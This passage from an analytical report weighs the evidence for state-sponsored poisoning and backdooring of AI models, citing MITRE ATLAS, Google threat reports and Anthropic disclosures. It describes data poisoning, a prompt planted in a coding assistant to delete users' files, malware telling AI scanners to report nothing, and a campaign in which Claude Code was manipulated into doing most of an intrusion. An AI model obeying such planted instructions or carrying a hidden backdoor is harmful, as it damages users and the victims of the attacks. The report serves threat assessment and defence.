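One of the two poisoning cases is Tay. The other involves VirusTotal, a site where people share suspicious files. Security companies use those files to train their detectors. Researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one kind of ransomware. Someone, still unidentified, had used a tool to turn a single ransomware file into many altered copies and uploaded them within a short time. Most of the copies wouldn't run, but several companies' products began to classify them as the ransomware. All the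 copies had the same creation time, which helped McAfee's researchers connect them. An attacker who had varied the times and spread out the uploads might have gone unnoticed.

ATLAS was never meant to be a complete count. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project with 16 organisations, including banks and security companies, that added more than 20 case studies. Outsiders can also submit cases, so the catalogue depends on what contributors come across and are willing to share. It has no entry for the Pravda network, the Social Design Agency's plan or Clock Tower X, although all three are public. The table's zero for retrieval manipulation shows how incomplete the catalogue is, because at least two states have paid for such work.

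MITRE also grades each technique by the evidence for its use. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines a "feasible" technique as one that has worked in a research or academic setting. A reader who doesn't know this definition might think an attacker could already use the technique on a real product.

The AI Incident Database is a public archive built largely from news reports, so its contents depend on what journalists cover. It includes the report on the Chinese ministry's 2023 warning, which describes a risk but no attack. Both this database and ATLAS include Tay and a scheme in which criminals used stolen passwords to get into cloud-hosted models. Because of this overlap, searching both databases provides less evidence than two independent searches would.

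### What governments and AI companies report

The US intelligence agencies publish an annual threat assessment. The one released on 18 March reflects the insights of all the agencies, according to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that it covers AI in combat and economic competition but omits disinformation. Lack of knowledge can't explain the omission, because the US government has publicly linked disinformation sites to Russian military intelligence. If the agencies knew of a poisoned model, they might omit it too.

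The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) makes the most direct statement about attacks on models. During 2025, Google saw no direct attacks on frontier models (the most advanced ones) by the state hacking groups and influence operations it tracks. It did see such groups use its model Gemini, and the report names at least six based in or linked to China, Iran and North Korea. The Iranian group APT42, for example, gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona the target would be likely to answer.

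The May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that the group APT45 was sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws. It also reports that a group it calls TeamPCP compromised software that surrounds AI models. Attackers then tried to move from that software into the victims' wider networks, for purposes such as ransomware and extortion. This shows that attackers can reach the AI supply chain, but these attackers wanted access to the victims' networks and had no apparent interest in changing what a model says.

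Other public records also mostly cover AI as a tool. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, use investigations at Anthropic to classify a year of cyberattacks in which hackers used AI, so a poisoned model would fall outside their subject. MITRE also runs ATT&CK, an older database of conventional hacking. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) lists an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure among the October additions.

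AI companies are well placed to notice this kind of misuse because the hackers have to use the companies' services, where they leave accounts, prompts and payment details. Someone who posts false pages for a crawler to collect doesn't need an account. Google's statement is therefore good evidence that the groups Google tracks weren't attacking Gemini directly. It is weak evidence about poisoned web pages and no evidence about groups that Google doesn't track.

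### Espionage and model copying

Two cases show what foreign groups have done with American AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign from that September. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense describes the group behind it, GTG-1002, as probably linked to China. The group manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into finding weaknesses in victims' networks, breaking in, collecting passwords and stealing data. According to Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026), the agents did 80–90% of the work, and people only checked the quality and made small adjustments.

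In the other case, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude by distillation, which means asking a model a great many questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic reported about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries, or roughly 670 per account.

There is less evidence of a wider pattern of Chinese copying than the number of sources suggests. ATLAS lists the case, and Staheli told the US-China commission that there was "growing evidence" of such copying, but both cite the same post by Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused. Google has independently seen attempts to copy Gemini, including one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, but attributes them to private companies and researchers around the world. None of these sources shows that the Chinese government ordered the copying, so it is a case of foreign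 companies taking a competitor's technology.

The espionage case fits the idea that states would rather use AI than corrupt it. The hackers wanted data, and a model that worked properly helped them get it. A company that copies a model also wants the original to be as good as possible. Poisoning Claude would have made it less useful to the hackers and made any copy of it worse.

However, the number of known cases exaggerates this preference. Imagine that states carried out ten espionage campaigns through AI companies' services and ten poisoning campaigns through the open web. If the companies exposed half of the espionage campaigns and somebody exposed 5% of the poisoning campaigns, the public would hear of about five espionage campaigns and probably no poisoning. States would seem to strongly prefer espionage even though they had used both methods equally.

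### When would a state choose poisoning?

Poisoning a model through the open web is slower and much less certain than stealing documents or copying a model. A state can read stolen documents straight away, and a company can test its copy of a model. Poisoning is also hard to aim, because a false claim that gets into a popular model reaches everyone who uses it, including the attacker's own citizens and allies.

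Staheli points out that many American developers rely on overlapping copies of the same web crawl, so a single campaign could affect several models at once. That makes poisoning more rewarding. She also thinks leading Chinese developers have more control over their data, which would reduce the risk of the poison reaching them. But she notes that Chinese companies also build on American models. A flaw that China planted in one of those models could end up in Chinese factories.

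A simple calculation shows how a government might compare its options:

expected gain = chance of success × value of success − cost, including the risk of exposure

Suppose a conventional break-in has a 30% chance of yielding secrets worth $10 million, and a poisoning campaign has a 1% chance of causing damage the attacker values at $100 million. Before costs, the break-in is worth $3 million on average and the poisoning $1 million. A government that could afford only one would choose the break-in. But most governments can afford both, and the poisoning would still be worthwhile if it cost less than $1 million. Evidence that a government steals secrets through break-ins therefore doesn't rule out that it also uses poisoning.

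Poisoning becomes more attractive in several situations:

- **The target is hard to break into but takes in outside material.** A military network with no internet connection may still run a commercial model that somebody else trained.
- **The state already has access.** An intelligence service with an agent inside a developer, or influence over a supplier, can test a backdoor before using it.
- **The target uses a small, specialised dataset.** TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* notes that systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies often rely on narrower data and fewer checks than large chatbots do. A few false records make up a larger share of such a dataset.
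- **The propaganda already exists.** Reaching AI systems then costs nothing extra.
- **A rival is copying the state's own models.** The developer can then give the rival bad training data simply by answering its questions badly.

American politicians and companies have considered the last of these. After a May 2025 hearing on trade secrets, Issa (2025) asked in *Questions for the Record from Representative Darrell Issa for Dr. Benjamin Jensen* how data poisoning might be used against foreign actors who spy on US AI companies, and whether similar methods had ever discouraged theft. Google already has defences that can make a copied model perform worse. If they work by altering the answers the copier collects, they are data poisoning under the usual definition, though Google would call them protection of its property. Google hasn't suggested that any government asked for them. Still, a developer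 in any country could poison a foreign model this way without breaking into anything, and the victim would have little standing to complain.

### Artists, activists and marketers

Many people who don't work for a government poison data or try to. Artists use a tool called Nightshade to make their images harder for a model to learn from, with changes that people hardly notice. Activists discuss filling the web with misleading text for future chatbots to absorb, and the Poison Fountain campaign is trying to do this. Some of these people want to protect their work from companies that use it without permission, while others want to make AI so unreliable that people stop using it.

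TechRadar doubts that efforts by artists and activists will do much to the big commercial models, because developers filter and review their data. It names no commercial model that they have damaged. Marketers have had more visible success with retrieval manipulation, as with the invented smartwatch in China. They also have the clearest reason to keep trying, since a chatbot's recommendation can bring in customers the same day.

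These groups show that people will go to the trouble of poisoning data, which makes it harder to argue that no state would. They also make any state campaign harder to identify. Suppose an investigator knows of 1,000 deliberate campaigns to influence AI, and states run ten of them, or 1%. The investigator finds that one campaign promotes a particular government's view of a border dispute. If 80% of state campaigns and 2% of private ones have such content, then eight state campaigns and about 20 private ones have it. The chance that a state is behind this one is 8 ÷ 28, or roughly 29%. The content raises the chance well above 1%, but a private author is still more likely.

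A state could also pay a marketing firm to do the work, and the pages would then look like any other client's. Some apparent attacks are accidents. Staheli told the commission that mislabelled examples or other poor data can create a backdoor without anyone intending it.

ATLAS lists the attacker as unknown in nine of its 18 incidents and gives only a username in one other. Any of these could be the work of a state, so the lack of a confirmed state poisoning is partly due to attackers not being identified. However, only one of the nine, the VirusTotal case, involves poisoned data.

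### Few attempts, failures, hidden successes or secrecy

States may have made few attempts. The best evidence for this is that the published plans of the Social Design Agency and Clock Tower X involve no backdoors. But both are propaganda contractors, and an intelligence service would be very unlikely to hire that kind of firm to sabotage a model.

A lack of opportunities is a poor explanation for the small number of public cases. ATLAS describes how researchers at the security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 private software stores, known as container registries, open to the internet. The registries held more than 1,000 AI models, and about 70% of the registries allowed strangers to change their contents. Anyone who found one of these could have replaced any model in it with an altered copy. Nobody has reported that a state did so, but owners who leave a registry open by mistake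 may also not check its contents.

States may also have tried and failed. ATLAS includes two failed attacks, neither attributed to a state. In July 2025 someone slipped a prompt into Amazon's programming assistant that told it to delete users' files. Amazon released the altered software four days later, but a mistake in the code stopped the prompt from running. In the other case, the security company Check Point found malware containing an instruction for AI-based virus scanners to report that they had found nothing. The instruction didn't work on the models Check Point tested. Both failures became public because the attackers left a file behind. If a developer's filter discards a false article, it leaves no trace in the model, so most failed attempts to poison pretraining data would never be recorded.

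Some attacks may also have succeeded without being noticed, because auditors who don't know what they are looking for seldom find a well-made backdoor. This explanation is more convincing for attacks by suppliers or insiders than for attacks by outsiders, who would also have had to get past filters and later training.

Finally, someone may have discovered an attack and kept quiet. A government might hide it to protect its sources or to study the attacker. A company has commercial reasons to stay silent. Anthropic's reports on espionage and copying present it as an alert victim with a product others wanted, whereas a report of a hidden flaw in its own model would frighten customers. Staheli called for a system in which organisations share evidence of attacks on AI, as they do for ordinary cyberattacks, so she evidently thinks the present arrangements are too weak.

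However, a government that kept such a discovery secret would give up a political advantage. American officials who want to discourage the use of Chinese models would have a strong reason to publish proof of a backdoor in one, and China's Ministry of State Security would have the same reason to expose an American one. Both governments have warned about the danger, but neither has named a case. This counts against the idea that they know of many, though each might keep quiet about a backdoor of its own.

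A combination of few attempts and failed attempts explains well why there are so few public cases of poisoning through the open web, since the method may not work and much of the poisoned material would never reach a model. It is harder to rule out that a supplier or insider has successfully planted a backdoor that remains hidden.

### How much the lack of cases proves

If several backdoors exist and each has the same chance of becoming public, then

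chance that none is public = (1 − chance of exposure)^number of backdoors

If there were ten backdoors and each had a 5% chance of exposure, the chance that none would be exposed would be 0.95^10, or about 60%, so an empty record would be quite compatible with ten successful attacks. If each had a 50% chance of exposure, that chance would fall to 0.5^10, or about 0.1%, and an empty record would be strong evidence that there weren't ten.

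The same formula shows how many backdoors the lack of public cases can rule out. If each backdoor had a 50% chance of exposure, there would be only a 3% chance that five had all stayed hidden, so five or more would be unlikely. If each had a 5% chance of exposure, it would take 59 backdoors for the chance that all had stayed hidden to fall below 5%.

Both calculations assume that exposures are independent, which they may not be. A new scanner might reveal many backdoors at once, and a single careful agency might hide all its backdoors equally well. If ten backdoors share one method, and there is a 50% chance that somebody discovers it and finds them all, the chance of hearing about none is 50% instead of 0.1%.

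The calculation also shows that finding no backdoors should never make an analyst think they are more likely to exist, because finding nothing is at least as likely when there is nothing to find. The common argument that the best backdoors are undetectable, and so the lack of detections is itself a warning sign, is therefore mistaken. Suppose an analyst begins by thinking it equally likely that there are ten backdoors and that there are none, then learns that nobody has found any. If each backdoor had a 5% chance of exposure, her estimate for ten backdoors should fall from 50% to about 37%. If each had a 50% chance, it should fall to about 0.1%. If exposure were impossible, it should stay at 50%.

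The possibility of an undetectable attack is therefore a reason to be uncertain, and perhaps to take precautions, but believing that one has happened requires other evidence, such as an order, a budget, a defector or a suspicious change to a training run. The campaigns to influence chatbots became public through a leak and a legal filing, so a backdoor could also become public without anyone detecting it in a model. This is less likely if only three people know about the backdoor than if a large contractor has written it into its monthly targets.

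The chance of exposure differs greatly between types of attack. Many chatbots show the pages they have used, so anyone can look for retrieval manipulation, and researchers have found state sources in the answers. Companies scan public model hubs for malware and find it, though sometimes with a delay. In one ATLAS case, the scanner at the model hub Hugging Face failed to flag malicious files because it could only check files it could read in full. Someone had apparently corrupted these files on purpose, but the harmful code still ran when a user loaded them. Another company later discovered them. If states were manipulating retrieval or planting malware on model hubs on a large scale, somebody would probably have noticed. A backdoor inside a commercial model is harder to find when outsiders can't examine the model's files and training data. The chance of exposure may then be closer to 5% than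 to 50%, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that there are no such backdoors.
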